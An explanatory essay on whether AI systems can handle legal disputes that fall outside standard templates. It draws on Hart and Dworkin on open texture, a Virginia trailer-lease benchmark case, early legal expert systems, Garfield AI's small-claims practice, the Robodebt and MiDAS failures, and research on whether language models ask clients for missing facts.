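# Whether AI can handle legal disputes that do not fit standard templates

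## What makes a dispute atypical

Lawyers, companies and courts use software for much routine legal work, such as small debt claims, standard contracts and common research questions. The older kind is the template system, which puts every case through the same fixed questions, rules or documents. Since late 2022 lawyers have also used language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text that produce answers in words. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) mentions a system for high-volume litigation that cut a junior lawyer's time responding to a complaint from 16 hours to three or four minutes.

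Savings like these depend on cases being similar. An atypical dispute is one that a standard procedure or form answer would get wrong, because of its facts, the state of the law, its rarity or the opponent's conduct. A language model does not need a fixed list of questions, so it may be useful where a template system is not. How useful depends partly on the technology and partly on whether the law contains an answer at all when none is obvious, which is an old question in legal philosophy.

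### Rules, standards, precedents and the course of a lawsuit

A legal rule attaches a consequence to a class of acts or things named in advance, such as vehicles in a park. A standard sets a looser test, such as reasonable care. The people who must comply with it decide what it means in their situation, and a court decides if a dispute arises. A precedent is an earlier court decision that guides or binds courts in later, similar cases.

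The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart compared rules and precedents in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). A father can tell his son that every man must take off his hat on entering a church, or he can take off his own and tell the boy to do likewise. The spoken rule looks clearer, because a boy who has only the example must work out which details matter, such as which hand his father used, how fast he moved, and whether he put the hat under the seat. Courts have the same difficulty with precedents. A lawyer who wants to escape one will argue that the present case differs in a way that matters, which is called distinguishing. Standards such as reasonable care leave even more open. Hart noted that stopping, looking and listening is usually reasonable care where one expects traffic, but it is useless if looking would not avert the danger, and it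 does great harm when a passenger is bleeding to death on the way to hospital.

A civil dispute is a claim by one party against another, usually over money, property or a promise, not a criminal prosecution. In the United States it typically begins when the plaintiff files a complaint, a document that sets out the facts and the legal basis of the claim. The defendant files an answer, or asks the judge to dismiss the case because the complaint would fail even if every fact in it were true. The parties then exchange documents and question witnesses under oath, in a stage called discovery. Either side may ask for judgment without a trial if no important fact is in dispute. Whatever remains goes to trial, where the plaintiff normally has to show that its version is more likely than not. The court then enters judgment, and the loser may appeal. Most cases settle before the process ends. Early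 mistakes are hard to undo. For example, a defendant who leaves a defence out of the answer may lose the right to raise it.

### Open texture, and whether hard cases have right answers

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) introduced the example of a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart held that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a surrounding "penumbra" of debatable cases that share some features with the standard case and lack others. Logic cannot classify an object in the penumbra, so someone has to decide and take responsibility for the decision.

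In the later chapter Hart called this feature of rules their open texture. However well a rule works in ordinary cases, its application to unforeseen ones remains undecided. More careful drafting would not remove open texture, because lawmakers do not know every combination of facts the future will bring and so have not fully settled what they want. The people who banned cars from the park preferred quiet to the convenience of drivers, but they never chose between quiet and a child's pleasure in an electric toy car. When a case about a toy car arises, an official has to make that choice by asking whether the toy resembles the plain cases closely enough in the respects that matter. Hart insisted that the decision is in effect a choice, though it need not be arbitrary, because the official can defend it with reasons.

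One can avoid the choice by fixing the word's meaning in advance. Hart imagined a judge who lists the features of a standard vehicle (it runs on land, carries a person and propels itself) and makes them the test in every case. The ban then covers the electric toy car but not the bicycle, whatever the effect on the park. Hart considered this formalism a vice, though he granted that it makes outcomes predictable. A template system works in much the same way, and for thousands of similar debt claims, that predictability may well justify the occasional bad result.

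The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that a rule's wording might not settle even the core cases. Schauer (2008), in *Vehicles in the Park*, recounts Fuller's example of a working military truck turned into a war memorial in the park. The truck is obviously a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but Fuller doubted that a rule against vehicles excluded it, and argued that nobody could tell without asking what the rule was for. This matters for automation because a dispute can look routine under the wording of a rule and still be atypical.

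Ronald Dworkin attacked Hart's idea that judges have a choice in such cases. In *No Right Answer?* (1978), he imagines a statute that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, Tom sues to enforce it, and the community is deeply divided over whether a Sunday signature is sacrilege. Few of the legislators had thought about it. Dworkin maintains that the question may well still have a right answer. The judge has a duty to enforce the contract if it is valid and to refuse if it is not, and lawyers speak as though every contract must be one or the other. Nor does disagreement show that there is no right answer, since historians can disagree about whether Richard III murdered the princes without anyone concluding that there is no fact of the matter.

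Opponents might propose a third category, an "inchoate" contract that the judge may choose whether to enforce. Dworkin concedes that a legislature could create one, for instance for parties aged sixteen to twenty, and that judges already have real discretion in some matters, such as choosing a sentence between three and five years. But he finds nothing in legal practice to suggest that contracts generally work this way. Opponents might instead claim that neither statement is true near a border, as when a man is on the edge of middle age. Dworkin argues against this too, and concludes that cases without a right answer, if they exist, are extremely rare in a mature legal system. In his wider theory, the answer follows from the principles that best fit and justify the settled law. A defender of Hart can reply that principles also conflict, and that a judge must still choose between them unless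 the law ranks them.

This disagreement affects what it would mean for AI to "handle" an atypical dispute. If Hart is right, a system that gives one confident answer to a penumbral question conceals a choice. It should instead identify the open point, set out the reasons on each side and leave the decision to someone with the authority to make it. If Dworkin is right, the question has a correct answer, and a system that reports only that the case could go either way has failed to find it. The system would then be hard to evaluate, because one side may be correct even when experts disagree, and a test based on the majority view would measure agreement rather than truth.

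A lawyer preparing a case would do much the same work under Hart's view as under Dworkin's, since the judge will want reasons drawn from the purpose of the rule and from the rest of the law. The views differ on what the judge does when ruling. Linna and Linna point out that a judge may not refuse to rule because the law is unclear. On Hart's account, the ruling in such a case makes a little new law, so giving the task to a machine would give it a share of public power, whereas on Dworkin's account the machine would be taking over a very difficult enquiry.

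### Five sources of atypicality

Open texture explains only some of the disputes that a standard answer cannot resolve. The working classification below sorts these disputes into five sources, based on what goes wrong rather than on legal doctrine.

Unusual facts are the most familiar reason a dispute is atypical. Either the wording of the rule fits the facts badly, as with the toy car, or it fits them well but produces a result that nobody would defend, as with the memorial.

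The law may be unsettled or conflicting even when the facts are ordinary. Two courts may have read the same phrase differently, or a general statute and a special one may both seem to apply. Amendments can also complicate a dispute, because a court must normally apply the version in force when the events happened, and transitional provisions may bring parts of a new law into effect on different dates.

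A dispute can be atypical because few past cases address the question it raises. The legal text may be fairly clear, but if no court has applied it to similar facts, the lawyer has to argue by analogy from more distant decisions. A language model also has less to draw on, because fewer judgments and commentaries on the question were available to train it.

A fourth source is missing information. The client may not have mentioned the deciding fact, or the other side may have the document that contains it. When such gaps persist, courts apply the burden of proof, the rules on which party loses if the evidence is insufficient. An AI system that overlooks these rules may guess the missing fact instead.

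Finally, a form answer is written for a case that stays the same, but an opponent in litigation adapts. The other side reads the argument, looks for its weakest step and changes its own argument in response, sometimes after withholding the document that would have revealed the weakness earlier.

This section separates the five sources because they have different remedies. More research may resolve a conflict between statutes, but it will not supply a fact that only the client knows, and neither research nor questioning the client will settle a question the law has left open. Most atypical disputes combine several of these sources.

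### Two leased trailers

A dispute over refrigerated trailers shows how little it takes to make a routine case atypical. The facts come from Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a set of research questions that practising lawyers wrote to test AI agents. A Virginia haulier chose two trailers from a national manufacturer and negotiated the refrigeration specifications. A financing company then bought the trailers for $85,000 each and leased them to the haulier for 60 months at $2,200 a month each, or $264,000 in all. Before the haulier signed the lease, the financing company gave it a complete copy of the purchase agreement, including the manufacturer's two-year warranty. Four months after delivery, both compressors failed. The manufacturer agreed to repair them but went into liquidation two months later, and the trustee refused to honour the warranty. The haulier stopped paying rent.

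Leasing law often lets a lessee withhold some rent for defective goods, such as trailers that cannot keep food cold. The Code of Virginia's *Default by Lessor* allows a lessee who notifies the lessor to deduct damages for the lessor's default from the rent. Special rules override that right in a finance lease, in which the lessor is in substance a lender. Title 8.2A of the code is Virginia's version of Article 2A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on commercial dealings that American states adopt with local changes. The title's definition of a finance lease, in the Code of Virginia's *General Provisions*, has three conditions: the lessor does not select, manufacture or supply the goods; it acquires them in connection with the lease; and the lessee gets access to the supplier's terms, or notice of its rights under them, in one of four specified ways.

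The original facts meet all three requirements. The haulier chose the trailers, the company bought them in order to lease them, and the haulier had the purchase agreement before signing. The haulier is a corporation, so this is not a consumer lease. The Code of Virginia's § 8.2A-407, *Irrevocable promises*, therefore makes the haulier's promises "irrevocable and independent" from the moment it accepted the goods. A lessee accepts goods if it has a reasonable chance to inspect them and does not reject them in time. In a finance lease, the Code of Virginia's *Formation and Construction of Lease Contract* excludes the lessor's implied warranties that the goods are of ordinary quality and fit for the lessee's purpose. The manufacturer's warranty passes to the haulier instead, but it is now a claim against a bankrupt estate. If the haulier stopped paying after six months, it still owes $237,600.

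The rule is harsh, but it has a rationale. According to the drafters' Official Comments, reprinted in UniCourt's *Uniform Commercial Code*, the lessee in such a deal looks to the supplier for performance and to the lessor only for money. Lawyers call the resulting duty to pay a "hell or high water" obligation. The lease in this case also states this duty expressly.

A model's answer that Vals AI publishes reaches this result by the same steps, but it quotes one subsection inaccurately. Virginia's published text of § 8.2A-407(3) is missing words and refers to a covenant "making the lessee's promises acceptance of the goods". The model's answer restores the missing words inside quotation marks. The correction makes sense and doesn't affect the result here, but a lawyer who copied it into a brief would misquote the statute.

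In a variation of this case, the financing company belongs to the same corporate group as the manufacturer, and its staff helped the haulier choose the trailers. The purchase agreement also arrived a week after the haulier signed the lease.

The first condition is open to dispute because Virginia's definition does not explain whether a lessor "selects" goods when it recommends a model and the lessee agrees. The drafters' comment favours the haulier, since it requires the lessor to stay out of the selection and gives this as the reason for releasing the lessor from liability. The lessor will answer that advice is not selection, and that the same comment lets a finance lessor do more than provide money. The lessor's corporate tie to the supplier does not settle the matter, because the drafters deliberately made no special rule for affiliated lessors and left the question to the facts of each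 case.

Late delivery of the purchase agreement looks more decisive than it is. It defeats only one of the four ways of meeting the third condition. The lease still qualifies if any of these is true:

- the lease was to take effect only if the haulier approved the purchase agreement;
- the haulier received, before signing, an accurate and complete statement of the supplier's promises, warranties and disclaimers;
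- the lessor told the haulier in writing, before it signed, who the supplier was (unless the haulier had itself chosen the supplier and directed the purchase), that the haulier was entitled to the supplier's warranties, and that it could ask the supplier for a full statement of them.

According to the comments, a copy of the manufacturer's warranty can serve as the statement if that is the warranty provided. The definition requires only that the lessee receive it, so a copy handed to the haulier while it was discussing compressors might be enough. A haulier that bases its case on the late agreement should expect the lessor to produce a document like this.

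If the lease fails the definition, § 8.2A-407 no longer applies, and the lessor may be bound by implied warranties because it did not exclude them. A merchant in goods of that kind gives an implied warranty of quality unless it excludes the warranty in suitable words, such as "as is", in a conspicuous writing. Whether a financing company is a merchant in trailers is arguable, though the lessor's membership of the manufacturer's group supports the haulier's argument that it is. A warranty of fitness arises if the lessor had reason to know what the trailers were for and that the haulier was relying on its skill in choosing them. The haulier could then deduct its damages from the rent, but the lease has a clause making payment unconditional. According to the model's answer, which cites an Iowa decision, this clause would bind the haulier even outside a finance lease. The drafters more cautiously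 accepted that parties may reach the finance-lease result by agreement, but left the force of such a clause in other leases to the facts and to other law. In Virginia, that law includes a court's power to refuse to enforce an unconscionable term.

The changed facts could help the haulier even if the lease remains a finance lease. A finance lessee may revoke its acceptance if a hidden defect substantially impairs the value of the goods and the lessor's assurances reasonably induced the lessee to accept them. A lessor that helped choose the goods may have given such assurances. The haulier would have to revoke within a reasonable time and notify the lessor, but the original question does not mention any notice.

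The haulier may still lose, but the statute alone no longer settles whether it must keep paying. Four of the five sources contribute to that uncertainty: the parties made a selection together, the drafters left a point to the courts, nobody has yet produced certain papers, and the lessor has fallback arguments. The date also needs checking, because Virginia amended parts of Title 8.2A in 2024, the year of the lease, although the definition of a finance lease is the same in the older text that UniCourt reprints.

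### Language models, retrieval and agents

A language model builds an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The software splits the question and any instructions into tokens, and the model calculates a probability for each token that might come next. The software picks one and adds it to the text, then the model recalculates the probabilities. These depend on billions of numerical settings. Developers adjust the settings first by having the model predict the next token across a vast body of text, and then by rewarding answers that people or automatic checks rate as good. Many current models also generate a long stretch of intermediate reasoning before the answer.

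This basic process does not look up statutes. A model can state the general rule on finance leases because so much of its training text discusses it. The uniform version of a sentence may have appeared in place of Virginia's defective one because the uniform wording is more common. The same process can produce a fabricated citation, which refers to a case, quotation or holding that does not exist. This happened publicly in *Mata v. Avianca*, an American case in which a filing cited invented decisions.

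In retrieval, a search program fetches relevant documents before the model answers and places their text alongside the question, so that the answer can rest on the current code rather than the model's imperfect memory of it. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools and choosing each step based on the last. Vals AI gives its agents a search engine for case law, a general web search, a reader for web pages, a tool for extracting passages from documents already fetched, and a way to submit the answer, with a limit of three hours. On the trailer question, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 made 38 tool calls. It began with web searches to frame the issue, then read the Virginia statutes and extracted passages, and ran a few targeted searches for cases before submitting. Another model, Kimi K2.6, made 174 calls, mostly web searches, but was no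 more accurate. In November 2026, the best agent satisfied every item on the marking list for only about 56% of the benchmark's questions.

How much these additions help depends on the source of the difficulty. Linna and Linna argue that retrieval can find the governing provisions, but that the system must still interpret terms that call for discretion, even when several agents divide the work. They reason from what judging requires and did not test any system, so their argument identifies where trouble is likely but does not measure it. The altered trailer case supports them on at least one point. An agent can fetch the definition of a finance lease in seconds and set out both readings of "select", but it cannot learn from any legal database what the financing company's staff told the haulier or which papers the haulier had when it signed.

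## Deciding which disputes an automated system can take

Anyone who automates legal work must first decide which disputes the system will handle and which will go to a person. This sorting, or triage, can miss an atypical dispute, which the system then treats as routine, or it can send a routine dispute to a lawyer, which raises the cost with little benefit.

Triage is difficult because it happens before much is known about the dispute. In both versions of the trailer dispute, the haulier might first tell a lawyer that the refrigeration had failed and that it had stopped paying rent. The versions differ in who chose the trailers and when a document arrived, and a system that doesn't collect these facts will sort both as routine.

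### A statute turned into a program

In the summer of 1983 Fariba Sadri, then a student at Imperial College London, translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logical rules, without expert legal help. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) describe the resulting program in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*. They chose the act partly because no case law had yet complicated it, and because citizenship depends mostly on concrete facts such as the date and place of a birth.

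Each rule has one conclusion and a list of conditions. For example, the act's opening provision covers children born in the United Kingdom to a parent who is a citizen or has settled there. In the program, person x becomes a citizen on date y under this provision if:

- x's place of birth is in the United Kingdom;
- x's date of birth is y;
- y is no earlier than 1 January 1983, when the act took effect;
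- at least one of x's parents qualified on date y.

Other rules define when a parent qualifies. The program works backwards from the conclusion the user wants to test. It checks each condition in turn, looking for a rule, a stored fact or a calculation that would establish it, and asks the user when it needs a fact about the person.

In the published example, the user asks whether Peter was a British citizen on 16 January 1984. The program asks for his date of birth (3 May 1983), whether he has died, whether he was born in the United Kingdom and who his father is. His father is William, so the program then has to establish William's citizenship. On the day before the act took effect, William held an older form of citizenship and had the right to live in the country, which made him a British citizen under the new law. After asking whether Peter ever renounced or lost his citizenship, the program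 answers yes. The user can type "why" at any question to see the rule behind it, or "how" at the end to see the chain of reasoning. A language model's explanation is more generated text, so it may not match the process that produced the answer.

The method does not resolve vague terms. The act uses expressions such as "good character", "reasonable excuse" and "sufficient knowledge of English" without defining them. The program assumes that these conditions apply and includes them in its answer, so that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. The answer is correct, but the user still has to decide the difficult question of whether Peter is of good character. Sergot and colleagues considered adding rules of thumb drawn from past cases, but left them out because such rules would not cover every case. They treated official discretion similarly. Where the act lets a minister read a period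 of twelve months as six years in special circumstances, the program has a separate rule that applies if the minister decides to do so.

Missing information caused a less obvious problem. The program treats a statement as false if every attempt to prove it fails. This works well for exceptions, because someone who cannot be shown to fall within an exception is normally outside it. But the act presumes that a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom has a qualifying parent, and is therefore a citizen, unless someone shows otherwise. If the provision were translated directly, the program would classify the child as a non-citizen, because it could not prove that an unknown parent qualifies. Sergot and colleagues noticed the fault and rewrote the rule, but foundlings are rare, and a program with the fault would have passed almost any test based on ordinary families.

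The group did not intend the program as a working service and tested it on only a limited number of real and invented people. The program showed that a computer can apply a statute made up largely of definitions if a person decides how the vague terms apply and supplies the facts.

### Gardner's attempt to separate easy from hard questions

Anne Gardner, who had degrees in law and computer science, wanted a program to recognise which questions it could not answer. She considered a question hard if experts would disagree about the answer. In her Stanford dissertation, *Artificial intelligence approach to legal reasoning*, she wrote that legal writers had more often taken the distinction between clear and hard cases for granted than explored it, and she proposed some first rules of thumb for drawing it. She published a revised version as a book in 1987.

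Her program dealt with offer and acceptance, the part of contract law that determines whether two parties have made an agreement. Susskind's review of the book, *Critical note—artificial intelligence and legal reasoning*, describes how it worked. The program tried to fit the events into a network of legal states, such as an offer followed by an acceptance. To decide whether an event was an offer, it applied definitions written as if-then rules. If two rules led to different results, it marked the question as hard. If the rules couldn't settle the question because a term was vague, it checked stored examples of what the term does and does not cover. The examples settled some of these questions, and the program left the others for a person.

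Suppose a buyer sends a telegram asking whether a seller will supply a carload of salt at a stated price. The telegram may be an offer, which the seller can accept, or only an enquiry. A program of this kind should detect that the point is arguable and that the existence of a contract may depend on it. Gardner planned a further level with enough knowledge to handle questions on which lawyers could reasonably disagree, but she did not build it and wrote that it would need much more research.

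Susskind admired the aim but doubted that the rules of thumb would work in larger branches of law. He also noted that users had to enter the facts in a formal language, and called the formal version of a salt sale "daunting". Whoever translates a client's story into such a language also has to choose which details to keep, and may discard the one that makes the case unusual. Commercial developers avoided the problem by having users answer plain questions and pick from menus. Susskind conceded that this requires more intelligent users, because they have to decide whether their facts fit the menu.

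Language models largely remove the need for translation, since they can read the client's own emails. They can also compare the facts with far more examples than Gardner could store by hand. But her program could mark a question as hard only if something in its rules or examples revealed the difficulty. Fuller's memorial truck would match a stored example of a vehicle, so the program would treat the question as easy. A language model can make the same mistake when an unusual dispute resembles a common one. Its expressions of doubt are a reliable warning only if it is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy.

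### Garfield AI and its £7,000 case

A service can avoid judging the difficulty of each dispute by accepting only one kind. Garfield AI, an English law firm, helps businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* reports that the firm takes debts of up to £10,000 and was considering small claims over housing disrepair next.

In May 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised the firm as the first in England and Wales to provide regulated legal services purely through AI. The authorisation covers an "AI-powered litigation assistant" that guides users through the small claims process up to trial. The system may not propose case law, because the SRA considers the risk of fabricated citations high. It takes a step only if the client approves it. The firm must supervise and monitor the system, more closely during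 the launch phase, and named solicitors remain responsible for everything it produces.

These restrictions are sensible, but they screen disputes only indirectly. The value limit reduces how much a client can lose, and the ban on proposing case law removes one source of error. The firm cannot use either to tell whether a particular debt raises a difficult question. A claim for a freelancer's unpaid invoice may depend on an ambiguous email or on whether poor work justified withholding payment, and either question can arise over £700 as easily as over £70,000.

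Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance human resources consultant and a client of the firm, claimed £7,000 in unpaid fees from a hospitality business, which brought a claim of its own against her (a counterclaim). The Law Gazette reports that she used Garfield to write the letters before the case, prepare and issue her claim, and answer the counterclaim. Shortly before the trial, the firm instructed a barrister, Dominic Li. In May 2026, after a three-hour hearing in Wandsworth County Court at which both sides had barristers, the judge awarded her the full sum and dismissed the counterclaim. Li's chambers, One Essex Court, believes this was the first time a regulated AI law firm had helped a client win a contested trial.

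Some accounts make the result sound more automatic than it was. The Pioneer's *AI-Powered law firm wins court case against human lawyers in UK first* (2026) reports, despite its headline, that a barrister represented each side at a hearing with several witnesses and cross-examination. Robbie (2026), in *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first*, wrote that no lawyer oversaw the work before trial. That is hard to reconcile with the SRA's terms, unless it means only that no lawyer reviewed each document as the system produced it. Young was more careful, saying that AI had replaced neither the judge nor the barrister.

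The cost is also uncertain. Taquidir spent about £400 on the case, according to the firm's account in Solicitor News' *SRA-regulated AI law firm wins first court case*, but The Pioneer describes the £400 as Garfield's charge for its services. The difference matters because court fees and a barrister's fee normally come on top of the platform's charge.

The case shows that the system's preparation was good enough to support a successful claim against an opponent with a barrister. The counterclaim makes this more impressive than winning an undefended debt claim. But the court did not publish its judgment, so outsiders cannot tell whether the legal issues were difficult or how much of the system's work a barrister had to correct. A single win also cannot establish a success rate. Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm* gives Garfield's own totals of more than 600 claims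 started and more than £500,000 recovered or resolved in just over a year. That is roughly £800 per claim started, but the totals do not include how many claims failed, how many were defended or how many the firm turned away.

As the counterclaim shows, a routine claim for an unpaid invoice can become atypical once the defendant replies. A service will miss that change if it sorts claims only at intake, so it needs to sort them again whenever the other side files something new.

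### Robodebt and MiDAS

Australia's Robodebt scheme and Michigan's MiDAS show what happens when people who do not fit a formula have no effective way out of it. Neither government system used a language model. Both applied fixed rules to people who had received benefits, and both treated missing information as evidence against them.

Australians on unemployment and similar benefits reported their income every two weeks, and the law based each payment on the income for that fortnight. From 2015 the government compared these reports with annual pay figures from the tax office and asked recipients to explain any difference. When a recipient did not reply, or could not document wages from several years earlier, the system spread the annual figure evenly over the period of employment in the tax record. It then treated any excess over the reported income as undeclared and calculated a debt.

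Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, loses the job, and claims benefits for the second half, truthfully reporting no income. If the tax record gives the whole year as the period of employment, averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the year's 26 fortnights. The system then counts A$1,000 of hidden income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. Averaging does no harm to someone with a steady salary, but the government applied it to people who had claimed unemployment benefits, whose earnings were commonly irregular.

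When the Federal Court of Australia approved a class action settlement in 2021, it said the government had asserted at least A$1.76 billion in invalid debts against about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them.

The error took years to stop. Recipients complained publicly from late 2016, and some members of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals set debts aside because an average does not prove what anyone earned in a particular fortnight. The government did not appeal against these decisions, and the tribunal did not publish them, so the scheme continued. Victoria Legal Aid then took test cases to the Federal Court. In November 2019, the government conceded in Deanna Amato's case that the averaged income could not support the debt. A Royal Commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had advised as early as 2014 that such averaging did not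 comply with the law.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. The software compared claimants' statements with employers' reports. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through an online account the person no longer used, and allowed ten days for a reply. Claimants who didn't reply or who gave certain answers could automatically be found to have committed fraud. Fraud requires intent, but a discrepancy may come from an employer's mistake or a misunderstood question. MiDAS also spread wages evenly over a period, so someone who had worked for only part of it could appear to have hidden earnings. The agency demanded repayment with penalties of up to four times the amount, and seized tax refunds and wages.

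The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. It found that 85% of the 40,195 made by the computer alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had played some part. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the 44% error rate suggests that adding a person does little good if that person mostly accepts the software's output. As in Australia, individual challenges exposed the problem. Claimants appealed, lawyers noticed the same pattern among their clients, and a federal lawsuit followed in 2015. The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings that August. Many people had learned of the accusation only when the agency took their money, after the ordinary appeal deadline had passed.

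The fault resembles the one Sergot and colleagues found in their rule on abandoned children. In each case, a system had no proof of a fact and assumed the opposite. A language model can do the same if it is instructed to reach a conclusion even when the file is incomplete, so a legal service needs a separate category for missing facts and a rule about who has to supply them. The service also cannot rely on complaints to reveal its errors, because the people affected may not understand the decision, may miss the deadline or may simply pay.

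Other features of these failures may not carry over to language models. A fixed formula makes the same mistake in every similar case, so once a court rejects it, officials can search their records for everyone affected. A language model may treat two similar claims differently because of how the claimants described them, which makes the people affected by its mistakes harder to find. But a language model can read a letter in which a claimant explains that she worked only from January to June. Robodebt's formula could not use that explanation unless she could turn it into figures for each fortnight.

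### What an accuracy figure hides

An invented example shows how a good overall result can coexist with bad results for atypical people. Of 1,000 claims, 50 are atypical. Triage catches 40 of these and sends them to lawyers, and the system handles the other 960 claims. It makes mistakes in 1% of the 950 typical claims and 60% of the 10 atypical claims that triage missed:

950 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.60 = 9.5 + 6 = 15.5 expected errors

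The system is therefore right in about 98.4% of the claims it handles. Yet about 6 of the 15 or 16 errors affect the 10 missed atypical claimants, who account for only 1% of those claims. They have a 6 in 10 chance of a wrong result, compared with 1 in 100 for a typical claimant.

Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of whether triage works. Without triage, the system would make 39.5 errors, 30 of them on the 50 atypical claims, but it would still be right 96% of the time. A manager who saw accuracy fall from 98.4% to 96% might not realise that triage had failed completely. Checking a random sample of the claims that passed triage is better, but the sample has to be large. A lawyer who rereads 100 of the 960 claims still has about a one in three chance of seeing none of the 10 that triage missed.

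So far the example has no false alarms. Suppose instead that triage also sends 5% of typical claims to a lawyer, and that a broader version catches 48 of the 50 atypical claims but flags 20% of typical ones. The figures below are averages and assume that lawyers make no mistakes.

| | No triage | Narrow triage | Broad triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical claims missed | 50 | 10 | 2 |
| Typical claims sent to a lawyer | 0 | 47.5 | 190 |
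| All claims sent to a lawyer | 0 | 87.5 | 238 |
| Expected errors | 39.5 | 15.0 | 8.8 |

If a lawyer's review costs £200, narrow triage costs £17,500 and prevents about 24 errors, at roughly £700 each. Broad triage costs another £30,100 and prevents only about six more, at over £4,800 each. Few people would spend that much to correct a mistake over a £1,000 invoice, but it may be well worth spending to prevent a false finding of fraud, which can lead to penalties and seized wages. The right amount of triage therefore depends on how badly a mistake harms the person concerned as well as how often mistakes happen.

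### The case for automating routine claims

These drawbacks have to be compared with what happens without automation, which for many small claims means having no lawyer. In the English small claims court, a winner generally cannot recover their lawyer's fees from the loser. A business owed £2,000 could easily spend that much on legal help, so it writes off the debt or goes to court without a lawyer. Young gives this as the reason for starting Garfield. The SRA's chief executive, Paul Philip, made a similar argument when approving the firm, citing the many people and small businesses that struggle to get legal services.

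AI can also help people with no firm behind them and no legal training pursue claims against large companies. Rose (2026), in *The student who used AI to win his claim against energy giant*, reports that an Oxford doctoral student with no legal training used AI to win a claim against the energy provider SSE, which had tried to charge him over a defunct electricity meter. This one case doesn't show how often such claims fail, since people who lose rarely make the news.

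The argument for automation is strong for claimants whose cases really are routine. A system that is right 99% of the time may be much better for them than giving up a valid claim, even if an excellent lawyer would do better. The argument is weaker for defendants. When claims cost less to bring, people bring more of them, and a defendant who does not understand the papers or misses the deadline can lose without a judge examining the evidence. If only creditors have the software, automation may widen their access to the courts while producing more judgments against debtors without review of the evidence.

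Triage also depends on someone being available to take the difficult cases. In the invented example, the system would have given the right result in 16 of the 40 atypical claims identified by triage. If none of the 40 claimants can afford a lawyer or find a free service to take them, turning them away spares 24 people a wrong result but leaves the other 16 without help that would have worked. Turning them away may still be right, because a badly prepared claim can cost court fees, provoke a counterclaim or prevent the claimant from suing again over the same matter. But a service that refuses atypical disputes improves access to justice for the people it turns away only if it can refer them to someone who will take their case.

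## Getting the facts from the client

Before a lawyer or an automated system can classify a dispute, someone has to find out what happened. Clients often do not know which facts matter legally, so an atypical dispute can look standard until someone asks the right question.

*LexPilot* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) gives an example based on a Chinese court judgment. Chen's sheep ate a farmer's crops, and the farmer took one of the sheep in retaliation. The police mediated, and the two neighbours signed a document. Days later Chen took 500 bundles of cornstalks from the farmer's field, and the farmer wanted to know whether to sue for their value of 4,500 yuan. The farmer did not describe the terms of the document, which may have given Chen the cornstalks. If so, this is not a simple claim over taken property. The language model Kimi K2.5 replied that the farmer could "absolutely sue" and never asked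 about the terms.

### How an interview differs from an exam problem

A lawyer who meets a client has to gather the facts before solving the problem, whereas a law exam gives the student all the facts needed, in a sensible order, and lets the student assume they are true. The lawyer listens to the client's story, thinks of rules that might apply, and asks about the facts each rule depends on. The answers may bring in a different rule and more questions. In the trailer dispute, a lawyer who knows the definition of a finance lease will ask who chose the trailers and which papers the haulier had before it signed. The lawyer will also want to see those papers, because clients misremember them.

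Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, similarly argue that legal benchmarks test only reasoning, because experts have already selected and ordered the facts. The scores therefore measure how well a model performs for a lawyer, and may overstate how well it performs for a self-represented litigant, who has no lawyer. Lou and Shin cite figures showing at least one self-represented litigant in 27% of US federal civil cases from 2000 to 2019, and in about three-quarters of the 20 million civil cases filed in state courts each year.

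In one experiment, lay people and lawyers drafted claims from the same facts on a mock court website. The lay people reported the relevant details less effectively. Retired judges, who did not know who had written each claim, rated the lay drafts lower overall, though some lay drafts rated well and some lawyers' drafts rated poorly.

Zhang and colleagues measured omissions more directly, with eight law students and eight other undergraduates. The students read the claims and facts of a real case for two minutes, then wrote from memory to a legal assistant as if they were the plaintiff. Each case depended on two points, and experts had marked the key facts for each point. The law students included 86.6% of the key facts. The other students included 68.1%, although their messages were almost as long. Of the 400 messages from students without legal training, 176 lacked at least one key fact.

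Real clients may do better or worse than the students did. They know their own affairs far better than someone who has read about them for two minutes, but they have to choose what to mention from months of events, whereas the students had just read a court's selection of the facts.

### Whether models ask for what is missing

Zhang and colleagues gave the incomplete messages to three models without telling them to look for gaps. Only 4% to 7% of the replies stated that the information was inadequate, while 34% to 41% simply predicted the result. Another 27% to 35% gave general advice that covered different possibilities for the missing fact. For example, one reply to a worker with unpaid wages explained who would owe the money if the boss had hired the workers and who would owe it if a foreman had. Such advice may be more useful than a refusal, provided the client can tell which possibility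 applies.

The LexPilot benchmark uses 432 Chinese civil judgments, 12 for each of 36 common types of claim. For each judgment, a language model wrote a complete conversation between a plaintiff and a lawyer, and a second version that left out decisive facts. Two legal experts corrected the conversations and checked the incomplete versions against the court's reasoning to make sure that the missing facts prevented a firm conclusion.

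Zhang and colleagues then tested ten models on three tasks. A language model played the client in tasks that needed one, and another marked the answers. In a sample, its marks agreed with the experts' marks 92.7% of the time.

The first task was to recognise whether a conversation was complete. The instructions told the model to predict the result if it had enough facts and otherwise to ask about one missing point. Claude Opus 5, the best model overall, recognised 83.6% of the incomplete conversations but only 61.3% of the complete ones, so it was more likely to ask an unnecessary question than to make a prediction too early. That is the more sensible error, since an unnecessary question takes a minute and a missed fact can lose the claim. Rates were much lower in the earlier trial, which used different models, but the difference suggests that developers can improve results considerably just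 by telling a model to check for gaps.

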